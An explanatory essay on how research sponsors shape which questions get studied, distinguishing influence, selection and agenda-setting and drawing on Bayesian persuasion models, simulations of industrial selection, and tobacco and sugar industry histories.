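# How Research Sponsors Shape Which Questions Get Studied

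## Three ways a sponsor can shape a body of research

Scientific research is usually paid for by a sponsor, also called a funder, which may be a government agency, a charity or a company. According to *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the proceedings of a US National Academies workshop, all three kinds fund health research, and any of them might push results in its own favour.

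People usually worry that researchers will find what their sponsor hoped for, and this does happen. But a sponsor can also skew a body of research in which every paper is correct, by funding some questions and not others. Coca-Cola's support for research on exercise and body weight is a well-known case. As O'Connor and Freeborn (2025) point out in *Industrial Distraction*, the scientists who raised the alarm accused nobody of fraud and did not call the research inaccurate. They worried that good work on exercise would draw blame away from sugary drinks.

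*Influence* means that sponsorship changes how a given researcher conducts, analyses or reports a study of a fixed question. *Selection* means that a sponsor funds people whose existing methods or views tend toward results it likes, without changing how they work. *Agenda-setting* means that a sponsor affects which questions, comparisons, outcome measures and framings researchers study, while the findings on each question remain sound.

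The three routes affect a study at different stages. Researchers choose a question, design a study, conduct it, analyse the data and report the results. Selection comes before all of these steps, when the sponsor picks a researcher, who brings the same habits to each one. Agenda-setting shapes the question and the design choices that determine what researchers compare and measure. Influence mostly affects conduct, analysis and reporting. Lisa Bero, a University of Colorado researcher who studies sponsorship bias, described a similar sequence at the National Academies workshop. She calls it a cycle because published results suggest the next round of questions. If she is right, a sponsor who shapes current questions also partly shapes later ones, including those that others fund.

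### Sound studies and the boundary rule

A *sound study* is one whose design, analysis and reporting give an unbiased answer to the question it addresses. Bias here means systematic error, as Higgins, Altman and Sterne (2017) define it in *Assessing risk of bias in included studies*, part of the handbook of Cochrane, which produces reviews of medical evidence. If researchers repeated a biased study many times, they would get the wrong answer on average. A small sound study can therefore still miss the truth by chance. A sound study can also address a question of no use to anyone, because soundness concerns only the answer.

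Design is the difficult step to classify, because a design decision can change the question or spoil the answer. Two such decisions in a trial are the comparator, which is whatever researchers test a treatment against (such as a placebo or a rival drug), and the endpoint, which is the outcome they set out to measure (such as survival). Choosing either one counts as agenda-setting if researchers do it before they collect data, but switching it after the data are in counts as influence.

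The line belongs there because "does this drug beat a placebo?" and "does this drug beat its best rival?" are different questions, and an honest trial can answer either one correctly. Switching endpoints once the data are in means choosing among answers instead of choosing a question. Suppose a drug does nothing and researchers measure ten independent endpoints, each with the usual 5% chance of a spurious success. The chance of at least one spurious success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and a team that presents the lucky endpoint as its main result will report a benefit that does not exist. Bero described real instances to the National Academies workshop. In sponsored trials of gabapentin for nerve pain, a statistically significant outcome replaced the primary outcome that the researchers had specified in advance.

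A sponsor may choose a weak comparator in advance because it makes a favourable result likely. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) includes this practice under "design bias". Under the boundary rule it is still agenda-setting, but that classification does not excuse it.

### A worked example

A hypothetical product causes 10 extra cases of illness a year per 1,000 users. If we ignore chance errors, every sound study of the harm will find that rate.

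A sponsor can influence the results a team reports. For example, a team might study the same harm twice and estimate it at 10 with public money but 6 with the manufacturer's money, perhaps because the second analysis drops some patients whose outcomes would raise the estimate.

In the case of selection, two teams use different methods. Team A's method misses some of the illness and always gives 6, while Team B's always gives 10. Neither team is influenced by who funds it. The manufacturer funds Team A, which can now run three studies for every one of Team B's. The average of the published results falls from 8 to 7, although neither team has changed its method.

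Under agenda-setting, every team that measures harm reports a harm of 10, no matter who funds it. The manufacturer pays its teams to measure the product's benefits instead of its harm, and they measure the benefits accurately.

| Comparison | Influence | Selection | Agenda-setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same team with and without the sponsor, on harm | 6 against 10 | No difference | No sponsored harm result to compare |
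| Sponsored teams against other teams, on harm | 6 against 10 | 6 against 10 | No sponsored harm result to compare |
| Questions that sponsored and other teams study | Harm in both | Harm in both | Benefits against harm |

Most research on funding effects looks for a gap between sponsored and unsponsored results on the same question. Such a gap alone cannot show whether sponsors influenced the researchers or selected them. Separating the two requires comparing the same researchers' work before and after they received the money. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, do this for Joel Morganroth, a cardiologist who tested drugs for irregular heartbeat in the 1970s and 1980s. He advocated the same methods before and after he began working with industry, so they attribute his prominence to selection, though one researcher's record is limited evidence about a field.

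Agenda-setting shows up only in the last row of the table, which compares lists of questions. Suppose 20 teams would have measured the harm and the manufacturer hires half of them to measure benefits instead. The average harm estimate is still 10, but its standard error is about 41% larger, because the standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of studies. If the manufacturer hires all 20, there is no harm estimate. If it instead pays for ten extra teams that would otherwise have studied something unrelated, the harm literature stays the same size and the benefit papers are published in addition to it. The damage therefore depends on what the researchers would have done without the sponsor, which cannot be determined from a count of published papers.

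### Why the usual checks miss it

Re-analysis of the original data by a second analyst can catch influence, because putting the dropped patients back in changes the 6 to a 10. Replication by an independent team can catch both influence and selection, because someone using Team B's method will not get Team A's figure. Reviewers can also rate each study's risk of bias by checking features such as random allocation, blinding, missing data and selective reporting. This may reveal the altered analysis, and possibly the flaw in Team A's method.

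The sponsored papers on benefits can pass all three checks. The second analyst gets the same benefit, the replication reproduces it, and the reviewers correctly rate the risk of bias as low. But each check needs an existing study, and harm studies that nobody ran leave no data to re-analyse and no result to replicate. The Cochrane handbook acknowledges this limit. Higgins and colleagues distinguish whether a study addresses an appropriate question from whether it answers that question without bias, and their assessment covers the second. Other chapters of the handbook deal with the first, but a reviewer who judges studies one at a time, however carefully, still cannot assess one that was never run.

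Preregistration, the practice of filing hypotheses and an analysis plan before a study begins, has the same gap. It guards against switched endpoints but does nothing about the choice of question. In *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, Heiss and Freiling (2026) warn that a company's influence over research questions or access to data can still bias preregistered studies. They want reviews to compare the topics as well as the results of studies with and without industry involvement.

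Some evidence from medicine suggests that risk-of-bias ratings can miss whatever is producing favourable results. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* (Akl and Khamis, 2019) reports a Cochrane review of drug and device studies, which found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable efficacy (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). Yet Bero, who worked on the review, told the National Academies workshop that the risk of bias did not differ significantly between the two groups. Companies would produce this pattern if they chose convenient comparators and endpoints, left their failed trials unpublished, or funded trials only of drugs already likely to work. The figure is therefore consistent with agenda-setting but does not establish it.

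### Whether it is bias, and whether anyone must intend it

Some philosophers would not call agenda-setting a bias. Reutlinger (2020), in *What is epistemically wrong with research affected by sponsorship bias?*, counts a study as affected only if a financially interested sponsor paid for it and its outcome is systematically wrong in the sponsor's favour. On his account, the fault in such research is that researchers make false claims about how far their data support a hypothesis. The teams measuring benefits in the example make no false claim, so his definition does not cover them. Reutlinger mentions the choice of topic as a possible further type of sponsorship bias but leaves it to others. His definition seems right for single papers. Agenda-setting is a problem in the collection as a whole, when a reader takes many papers on benefits and few on harm to mean that the harm is small.

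A sponsor can mislead readers without meaning to. O'Connor and Freeborn use "industrial distraction" for deliberate cases, in which a company funds and publicises accurate research on, for example, other causes of a harm to draw attention away from its own product. They argue that such research tends to damage public belief precisely when its sponsor uses it cynically. But a reader who sees only the papers sees the same ones whatever the motive, though motive surely matters for blame and a cynical sponsor will probably publicise convenient findings more. A charity that pays only for the search for a cure may leave prevention unstudied out of devotion to its patients, and a ministry may fund what its own programmes can use. Most evidence on sponsorship concerns companies, partly because lawsuits have exposed their files. Bero and her colleagues' scoping review, a broad survey of studies on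 sponsors and research agendas, dealt with corporate sponsors. This focus on companies doesn't show that other sponsors have no agenda.

### Hard cases

Often a sponsor funds people who already study a convenient topic, which combines selection and agenda-setting. In the mid-twentieth century, the sugar industry paid Harvard doctors to work on diet and heart disease. Zócalo Public Square's *How Powerful Interests Use Science to Sway Public Opinion* recounts historians' argument that these doctors already blamed fat and had published influential research saying so. The money could have enlarged the literature on fat without changing anyone's mind. In Morganroth's field, researchers also differed in the endpoints they used. He measured whether a drug suppressed irregular heartbeats, which takes days or weeks, while a more cautious group at Harvard measured deaths, which takes years. By funding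 researchers like Morganroth, drug companies also funded the quicker endpoint, and Holman and Bruner describe how it became the field's default. Results from a large trial, reported in 1989, showed that the drugs suppressing those heartbeats raised the risk of death.

Framing can become influence. Sheldon Sommers, a scientist whom the tobacco industry paid through its research council, testified in court that smoking was not a cause of lung cancer "in the scientific sense", because a cause had to be necessary and sufficient for its effect. Reutlinger treats this as a sponsorship bias in the choice of concepts. If Sommers had openly asked whether every smoker gets lung cancer and only smokers do, "no" would have been a correct answer to a pointless question. It was misleading as an answer to the question the court cared about. A milder and probably more common case is the call for proposals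 that the nutrition scientist Marion Nestle describes in Food Politics' *Industry-funded research #4*, in which food trade associations offer money for research "to demonstrate the benefits of our product". That wording sets a topic, screens out applicants who doubt the benefits, and shows successful applicants what the sponsor hopes to read.

The date rule alone would misclassify some industry-funded studies of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, as agenda-setting. These studies tested whether low doses cause harm, using a strain of rat that researchers had reason to think insensitive to substances of this kind. Although the rats were chosen in advance, the choice biased the answer, whereas choosing a different comparator changes the question. The studies were not sound, and the sponsor's part in them counts as influence if its money prompted the choice of rat, or as selection if the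 laboratories would have used that strain anyway. The choice of rat does not fully explain the difference between industry-funded and government-funded results. In the survey on which Reutlinger relies, after the studies that used this strain were removed, 94 of 98 government-funded studies still reported significant effects, and none of the 8 industry-funded studies did.

In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) describe a tobacco-industry practice they call "biased production", in which the industry paid for research and published the results only if they supported its views. This is influence, even where each published paper is sound, because withholding a study is a decision about reporting. What they call "selective sharing", promoting independent scientists' research that helps the industry, fits none of the three terms because it changes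 what the public hears about, not the research itself.

Trial runs are the hardest case to classify. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that social media companies can test study designs privately and then publicly declare, before the official data collection, a design they have reason to expect will produce favorable results. The endpoint is officially declared before the data are collected, but the company has already seen how the candidate designs performed. The choice counts as influence if the private trials addressed the same question, but the evidence for that is in the company's own files.

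## Formal models of how sound studies can mislead

Philosophers and economists have both modelled how accurate evidence from a self-interested source affects a perfectly rational reader, and they seem to reach opposite conclusions. O'Connor and Freeborn argue that such evidence can mislead her. Economists who study persuasion have proved that her beliefs will be right on average if she knows how the sponsor chose the evidence. The conclusions differ because the models make different assumptions about what she knows. Both assume that she practises *Bayesian updating*, which means that she uses the rules of probability to revise a probability when she gets new evidence. The probability she starts with is her *prior*, and the one she ends with is her *posterior*.

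### Two causes of one harm

O'Connor and Freeborn model industrial distraction with a causal network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of its probability under every combination of its causes. Their introductory example is sneezing, which a cold or a high pollen count can cause. Someone who gives each cause a 50% chance and then starts sneezing should raise her estimate of the chance that she has a cold to about 65%. If she then learns that the pollen count is high, she should lower it to about 53%, because the pollen already accounts for the sneezing. Bayesians call this *explaining away*, and it happens even though colds and pollen are unrelated.

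In the soda version, the harm is a rise in obesity in some population, and the two possible causes are a high intake of sugary drinks and a high rate of sedentary living. The learner gives each cause a probability of 0.8 and treats them as independent, so her probability that both are present is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The "before" column below shows the chance that obesity rises in each case. Weighting each chance by the probability of its row gives her overall probability that obesity rises, 0.576 + 0.128 + 0.128 + 0.004 = 0.836.

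| Sugary drinks | Sedentary living | Probability of this combination | Chance that obesity rises, before | Chance that obesity rises, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.64 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| High | Low | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Low | High | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Low | Low | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Overall | | 1 | 0.836 | 0.836 |

The learner now reads sound research, perhaps paid for by a soda company, which convinces her that sedentary living does more to cause obesity than she had thought. O'Connor and Freeborn assume that she doesn't change her mind about how common each cause is, how likely obesity is to rise overall, or how likely it is to rise when neither cause is present. She raises the two entries for sedentary populations, so something else has to fall if the total is to stay at 0.836. The only entry left is the one for populations that drink a lot of soda and are not sedentary,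 and it drops from 0.8 to 0.5. (The 0.95 and 0.9 in the table are one pair of raised values that yields their 0.5, and other pairs would too.)

A modest change in one belief produced a large change in another. The raised entries add 0.64 × 0.05 + 0.16 × 0.1 = 0.048 to the total. The soda entry has a weight of only 0.16, so it must fall by 0.048 ÷ 0.16 = 0.3 to keep the total unchanged. The learner also expects less benefit from cutting soda. Averaged over sedentary and active populations, she used to think high soda intake added 0.22 to the chance of rising obesity, and she now thinks it adds 0.12. The size of these changes depends heavily on the priors. If each cause had started at 0.5, the soda entry would have fallen only to 0.65 after the same two entries were raised.

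Her new entry for soda may still be correct. The overall chance is a weighted sum of four entries, so if the total, the weights and the other three entries are accurate, the soda entry must be too. If the true soda entry was 0.8 all along, she must have been wrong about something she held fixed, possibly the total. With the raised entries and soda still at 0.8, the chance that obesity rises is 0.884. A direct study of soda drinkers would expose the mistake, but a soda company has little reason to fund one.

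O'Connor and Freeborn also give a version that is easier to compare with other models. In it, the table stays fixed at its starting values, and the learner is unsure whether each cause is at work. She starts with a probability of 0.6 that high soda intake leads to obesity and 0.4 that sedentary living does. Once she is certain that obesity has risen, these probabilities rise to about 0.77 and 0.52. If she then becomes certain that sedentary living is a cause, the probability for soda drops to about 0.63, close to the original 0.6.

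### Spurious remedies and side effects of policy

A company can also draw attention to something that promises to make its product harmless. O'Connor and Freeborn's example is the sugar industry's promotion of research on a vaccine against tooth decay. In their model, a learner starts out 60% sure that sugar causes tooth decay and 10% sure that an effective vaccine exists. When she learns that decay has risen, she becomes 93% sure about sugar, but this falls to 75% if she then comes to believe in the vaccine. The news of rising decay multiplies her odds on sugar by about nine when she thinks a vaccine unlikely, but only by two when she is certain there is one, because a vaccine would protect people's teeth whatever they ate. If the model also includes a rival cause of decay that she starts out 40% sure of, believing in the vaccine leaves her 77% sure of the rival and only 63% sure of sugar.

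This technique usually requires a false claim. O'Connor and Freeborn reason that a company whose remedy worked would need no propaganda. That seems a little hasty, since a company could still gain by overselling a remedy that removed a tenth of the harm. In the case of tooth decay, though, no vaccine exists, so a learner who believes in one has made a mistake that careful updating will not fix. Research on a possible vaccine can still be sound, and paying for it is agenda-setting. The false claim is that the vaccine is available, or nearly so.

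Companies can also use accurate research against a policy that threatens them by pointing to its side effects. For example, wind power reduces global warming but harms birds. Once we know that the turbines will be built, evidence about birds doesn't change our estimate of the climate benefit. If research raises the probability of harm to birds to 0.9, the policy as a whole rightly looks worse. But people can be misled even if everything they believe about turbines is true, because they aren't comparing wind power with fossil fuels, which do far more damage to birds according to the evidence that O'Connor and Freeborn cite.

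### Persuasion with every result disclosed

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask whether one person can gain by choosing what another finds out, when the other is rational and understands the motive. Their main example is a prosecutor who wants to convince a judge. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge wants to decide correctly and regards convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one as equally bad, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least one half (they assume that a tie goes to the prosecutor). The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses the investigation, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask expert witnesses. The judge knows which investigation he chose, and the law requires him to report the outcome in full.

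If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the probability of guilt remains 0.3 and the judge acquits everyone. If he settles every case beyond doubt, she convicts 30 defendants in 100. He can win more convictions with a test that every guilty defendant and some innocent ones fail. Suppose he establishes only whether each defendant was in town on the night of the crime, and that all of the guilty were, along with three in seven of the innocent. Then 60 of the 100 defendants were in town, 30 guilty and 30 innocent. When the judge hears that a defendant was in town, she puts the probability of guilt at one half, which is just enough for her to convict. When she hears that a defendant was elsewhere, she knows he is innocent and acquits. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent.

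No honest investigation can produce more convictions than this. Let *p* be the probability that the judge convicts, and let *c* and *a* be her average posteriors in the cases where she convicts and acquits. Her posteriors must average out to her prior:

*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *a* = 0.3

She convicts only if her posterior is at least 0.5, and *a* cannot be negative, so 0.5 × *p* can be at most 0.3 and *p* at most 0.6. In other words, at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty, and only 30 people are guilty, so she can convict at most 60.

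After any experiment, a rational person's possible beliefs must average to the belief she held before it. If she expected a study to raise her belief, she should have raised it already. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that rationality places no other restriction on what a sponsor can do to her beliefs, because for any spread of later beliefs with that average, some experiment produces it.

The prosecutor's investigation does not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Without it, she acquits everyone and decides 70 cases in 100 correctly, because 70 defendants are innocent. With it, she convicts all 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she still decides 70 cases correctly. Her 30 errors are now convictions of innocent people instead of acquittals of guilty ones.

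The prosecutor does need to know the judge's prior quite precisely. If the judge believes that only 25 defendants in 100 are guilty, a guilty result from the same test raises her probability of guilt to only about 0.44, so she acquits everyone. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know the rate of guilt and faces an experienced judge who does.

The prosecutor should also investigate only if the judge would otherwise acquit. If her prior probability of guilt is above one half, she convicts by default, and an investigation can only reduce his chance of conviction. A manufacturer whose customers already believe its product is safe is in the same position. It gains nothing from a study of the harm, however honest, and may lose a great deal.

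Partly informative studies help the prosecutor because the judge has only two options. Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a lobbyist who commissions a study for a politician. The politician can set a policy anywhere between 0 and 1 and wants the socially best one. The lobbyist wants a mixture of that policy and an extreme one, with a weight of α on the socially best policy. On average, his payoff is a constant plus (2α − 1) times the square of the policy the politician expects to be best. Information makes that expectation vary, which raises the average of its square. For example, a certain 0.5 has a square of 0.25, while an even chance of 0.3 or 0.7 has an average square of 0.29. So the lobbyist wants a study that reveals everything if α is more than one half and no study if it is less, and he never does better with a partly informative study.

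Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that this fits badly with the tendency of industry-funded studies to favour industry. They suggest that the audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may be unable to commit to leaving the results alone, or that real payoffs may differ from those in the example. The last explanation seems likely, at least for medicine, because a drug regulator who must approve or reject a product is more like the judge than the politician.

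All of this assumes that the sponsor cannot distort or hide results. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption by pointing to practices such as preregistration, which major medical journals require for trials. They also show that the outcome stays the same if the sponsor can withhold results, as long as the reader knows which study he ran and can verify whatever he does report, because the reader can then treat silence as bad news. Even if those conditions fail, the 60% conviction rate remains an upper limit, because no other way of communicating with a rational judge would get the prosecutor more convictions.

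### Whether the rational reader is misled

The averaging property is consistent with O'Connor and Freeborn's example, in which a learner reads accurate research on sedentary living and becomes less confident that soda causes obesity. Once she knows that obesity has risen, she gives soda a probability of 0.77 and sedentary living 0.52. Suppose that a study will settle whether sedentary living is a cause, and that the result will be published either way. If the answer is yes, her probability for soda falls to 0.63. This is the outcome the soda company would like, and the only one O'Connor and Freeborn describe. If the answer is no, her probability for soda rises to 0.92. The average, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is, is 0.52 × 0.63 + 0.48 × 0.92, or 0.77, which is where she began.

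Now suppose that the company already knows whether sedentary living is a cause and publicises research on it only if it is. A learner who knows this policy can't be misled by it. When she hears nothing, she infers that sedentary living isn't a cause and raises her probability that soda is a cause to 0.92. A learner who doesn't know the policy stays at 0.77 when she hears nothing and drops to 0.63 when she hears something, so her probability for soda averages about 0.69 when it should average 0.77. The research she reads is accurate and she updates correctly on all of it, but she doesn't take into account how the company decides what to publicise.

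Kamenica (2019) says the theory concerns decision makers who understand how information is generated, and this assumption protects the judge. O'Connor and Freeborn's learner lacks this understanding, because her network contains soda, exercise and obesity but no sponsor. O'Connor and Freeborn consider the objection that accurate data should lead to accurate beliefs. They reply that companies supply too much information about distracting causes and too little about their own products, that companies choose causes the public isn't yet thinking about, and that the media often overstate results. The first two points concern how the evidence was selected, which a fully informed Bayesian would take into account. Their learner interprets each study rationally but doesn't account for this selection. This probably describes most readers, who may do even worse, since people tend to believe a claim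 more when they hear it repeatedly, even if they know it is false.

A reader who understands the sponsor's motives can correct for its choice of what to study, but she still lacks the evidence that the missing study would have provided. Suppose she supports a soda tax only if she is at least 70% sure that soda is to blame, and she is currently 77% sure. An honest study of sedentary living, published whatever it finds, has about an even chance of lowering her confidence to 63%, and she will then oppose the tax. That is the right decision by her own standard, since soda is to blame in only 63% of situations like this one. But if soda is to blame in this case, it goes untaxed, and she could have learned that only from a study of soda.

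Being right on average also requires the right prior. If half of all defendants are guilty and the judge thinks that only 30% are, a conclusive investigation will on average raise her belief from 0.3 to 0.5. A prosecutor who knew the true rate would expect this increase, but the judge would not. Alonso and Câmara study disagreements of this kind in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*. In one of their examples, a politician can run a trial of a policy before a bureaucrat implements it, hoping that the result will make him work harder. If they share a prior, no trial helps her. If she is more optimistic than he is, she expects an honest trial to bring him closer to her view. This suggests that a company that sincerely believes in its product has a reason, which a cynical company lacks, to pay for honest research.

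### What a rival sponsor changes

When the judge hears that a defendant was in town, she is exactly undecided, and Kamenica and Gentzkow note that even a little more information would then help her. Suppose a defence lawyer, who wants acquittals as badly as the prosecutor wants convictions, can order another honest test. The lawyer needs only a test that identifies one guilty person among the 60 and gives no information about the others. The judge convicts that person. Of the remaining 59, 29 (about 49%) are guilty, so she acquits them all, and convictions fall from 60 to one.

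A prosecutor who expects the defense to order further tests should choose an investigation that establishes guilt or innocence in every case, because no later test can change the judge's mind once the judge is certain. He then gets 30 convictions, and the judge decides all 100 cases correctly even though neither lawyer cares about justice.

This good outcome requires a rival with the opposite interest on the same question and the money and access to investigate it. Nutrition research has sometimes come close. According to Zócalo Public Square, while the sugar industry was paying the Harvard doctors who blamed fat for heart disease, the dairy and egg industries were funding John Yudkin, the leading advocate of the view that sugar was linked to the disease. Someone who read both sides would at least have seen evidence on both foods. But neither side had reason to fund a study that would hurt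 them both, such as one on whether people should eat less.

Many harms have no wealthy opponent. The people a product will make ill in twenty years don't know who they are and have no research budget. A second soda company would not help them, since it would want the same exercise research as the first. A public funder is the obvious candidate for a rival sponsor.

### When the sponsor picks people and methods

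In the models above, the sponsor decides what researchers or readers find out about. Holman and Bruner instead model a sponsor that selects which researchers to fund. Their critics might suspect that money swayed the cardiologists who tested drugs for irregular heartbeat, if only unconsciously. Holman and Bruner therefore simulated researchers whose beliefs and choice of experiments don't respond to funding, to see whether the field could go wrong anyway.

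Holman and Bruner adapted a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. Twenty researchers choose between two treatments, one of which succeeds 50% of the time and the other 45%. In the heart example, the better treatment is withholding the drug. In each round, every researcher tries the treatment they currently think is better, shares the results with colleagues and updates by Bayes' rule. Holman and Bruner let researchers differ in output, from 50 to 100 trials a round, and in method, so one laboratory can record more successes for the drug than another because it defines success differently. They also added a 2% chance each round that one researcher leaves. The replacement copies the method of an existing researcher, and productive researchers are more likely to be copied.

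Industry then pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin (three percentage points in the main simulations). The funded researchers' results then count for more with their colleagues, and they train more of the newcomers. For instance, if one of twenty researchers leaves and the other nineteen each run 75 trials a round, each has about a 5% chance of passing on their method to the replacement. If industry pays for 100 extra trials by one of them, that researcher's chance rises to more than 11%.

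Even modest industry funding made the simulated community significantly less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger amounts made it less likely still. When everyone used the same method, funding didn't have this effect, because industry had no researchers to favour over others. Uniform methods wouldn't necessarily protect a real field, though, because its researchers could all agree on a bad method. In the simulation, methods vary around the true success rates, so a community with no variation measures them correctly by construction.

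The researchers reach wrong conclusions because they pool their colleagues' successes as if every laboratory defined success the same way. A researcher who knew what each colleague counted as a success could adjust for the differences, much as a reader who knows a sponsor's habits can. Adjusting was especially hard in the heart case, because cardiologists disagreed in good faith about which measure was right.

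Public money can make the problem worse. Holman and Bruner added a public agency to their model that funds any researcher who runs more than 75 trials a round. Someone who runs 60 trials and gets industry funding for 20 more now qualifies for public money too, so the agency ends up favouring the same methods as industry. The community did much better when the agency ignored industry-funded trials in judging productivity. In reality, many of the industry-funded heart researchers also held grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Companies could also withdraw their support, as they did from Robert Winkle. He was an early enthusiast for the drugs, but the companies cancelled his contracts after he found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous testing.

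Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) also simulated industrial selection and found that industry can more easily move a scientific community's consensus to the opposite conclusion when the community's approaches are more varied, although philosophers of science usually regard such variety as a protection against bias. Adding a funder that gave out money at random seemed to counteract the effect, so they suggest allocating some research funding by lottery. Presumably this works because a lottery doesn't favor output that industry has paid for. A lottery among proposals would do less to counter agenda-setting, though, since it can't fund a question that nobody has proposed to study.

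Regulators can reduce the variety of methods by specifying what evidence they will accept. In *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, Beyermann (2025) argues that the rules for bringing a drug to market limit industry's ability to bend research in this way, while patents can give some companies the resources to bend it. But companies also try to influence which methods regulators accept. Drug manufacturers convened the conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the heart drugs, and they chose Joel Morganroth, who favoured the quicker endpoint, as chair. According to Holman and Bruner, one speaker argued that measuring deaths would be unreasonably expensive. Researchers with other views attended but were not given a platform.

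### How far the numbers can be trusted

The 60% limit on convictions is a theorem, so it holds for every possible investigation as long as the judge is rational and the prior and threshold are as stated. A simulation supports a weaker conclusion because it covers only the settings tried. However, Holman and Bruner report the same general pattern in both densely and sparsely connected communities, which makes it less likely that their result is an accident of one set-up.

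None of these results shows how often sponsors do this or how much difference it makes. The priors of 0.8 for soda and sedentary living, the five-point gap between the treatments and the 2% turnover are illustrative, and changing them can change the answer a lot, as it did when the soda entry fell to 0.65 instead of 0.5. The heart drugs can't test the simulation, because Holman and Bruner designed it with that case in mind. The simulation does refute the claim that a field can go wrong in this way only if its researchers are corrupt. The size of the effect depends on which studies the money displaced and how many readers took the sponsor's choices into account.

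## What internal documents and histories show

Formal models show that a company could gain by paying for accurate research on other causes of a harm. The best evidence of whether a real company chose its topics for that reason is usually what its staff wrote to one another in private. Outsiders can rarely read such papers. The tobacco companies are the main exception, because whistleblowers leaked some of their files and lawsuits exposed others, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, a study of the companies' involvement in scientific events.

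### Tobacco

In the early 1950s several studies linked cigarettes to lung cancer. The heads of the biggest US tobacco companies turned to John W. Hill, who ran a large public relations firm, and in 1954 they founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes Hill's view that the companies would do better to support science than to shun it, because money for sceptics would keep a controversy going among scientists. David Michaels, a professor of public health at George Washington University, quoted an industry memo containing the phrase "doubt is our product" in a talk that appears in the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023).

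A board of outside scientists approved the council's ordinary grants, many of which went to basic research on cancer and heart disease, but its "special projects" bypassed that board. *Lawyer Control of the Tobacco Industry's External Research Program* (Bero et al., 1995), a study of leaked papers from one company, Brown & Williamson, found that lawyers had considered litigation and publicity when picking projects.

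Funding basic biology suited the cigarette companies because the research was unlikely to incriminate their products and earned them goodwill among scientists whose good opinion might be useful in court. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe a programme that the physicist Frederick Seitz ran for R.J. Reynolds between 1979 and 1985. It gave $45 million to medical researchers, including Stanley Prusiner, who later won a Nobel Prize for discovering prions, the misfolded proteins behind some brain diseases. In *Golden Holocaust* (2011), the historian Robert Proctor treats much of the industry's public science as a decoy.

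The industry also promoted research on other causes of lung disease, including asbestos, coal smoke, air pollution and early marriage. Some of these causes are real, which made them useful to the industry. It was less careful in its newsletter for doctors, which Michaels recalled running a story headlined "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men".

Tobacco companies did study the harm of smoking. Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz (2017), in *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies*, note that the companies' research was often decades ahead of other scientists' and that they did not publish results that hurt them. Withholding results goes beyond choosing which questions to study, so the industry's programme as a whole is a poor example of pure agenda-setting. The public grants for basic biology are a better example, because most of that research was probably sound.

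The tobacco industry's motives for funding research are not always clear, even from its private papers. In 1997 the Center for Indoor Air Research, which tobacco companies funded, drafted a list of reasons to pay for work on asthma and allergies. The reasons quoted in *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* include that asthma was increasing, especially among inner-city residents, and that it could be fatal. A health charity could have given the same reasons, but talking points that Philip Morris prepared in the same decade suggest another possible motive. In them, the company blamed children's breathing problems on damp homes, infections, heredity and gas cooking, but not on tobacco smoke.

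Tobacco companies also looked for ways into publicly funded research. Between 1989 and 1999 they ran a programme of scientific consultants who compared second-hand smoke with outdoor air pollution. They recruited the consultants in several Southeast Asian countries and paid them through a law firm in Washington. According to *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia*, the companies encouraged these consultants to seek research assignments from government bodies, which would make the group more credible. A ministry that hired one of them might have funded research questions shaped by the tobacco industry without knowing it.

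### Sugar and tooth decay

The sugar industry was funding science before the tobacco companies had a research council, and the tobacco committee later hired the sugar foundation's first scientific director. The sugar papers came to light by luck in 2010, when Cristin Kearns, a dentist turned researcher, searched online and found that Roger Adams, a chemist who had advised the industry's Sugar Research Foundation, had left his files to the University of Illinois archives. The files held 319 documents about the foundation and its successor. Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015) used them in *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* to reconstruct how the industry dealt with research on tooth decay.

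In its 1950 annual report, the foundation wrote that its dental research aimed to control decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". It conceded in the same passage that evidence implicated sugar, and that until recently most dentists had thought cutting carbohydrates, particularly sugar, was the only practical remedy. This is a clear example of agenda-setting. The foundation could leave the obvious remedy out of its research without anyone having to deny that sugar damages teeth.

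From 1967 the foundation helped to fund Project 269, in which Bertram Cohen, at the Royal College of Surgeons of England, worked on an enzyme to break up dental plaque and a vaccine against decay. US government scientists had already investigated both. The enzyme had shown some promise in rodents, but a vaccine had failed in hamsters. The foundation contributed only $12,000 over about three years to the project, which cost $120,000 a year and was funded mostly by makers of chocolate and confectionery. The industry had chosen a topic that suited it and a researcher who seems to have needed little persuading. Cohen told a newspaper in 1968 that removing sugar's harmful effects would be far better than denying people a pleasure.

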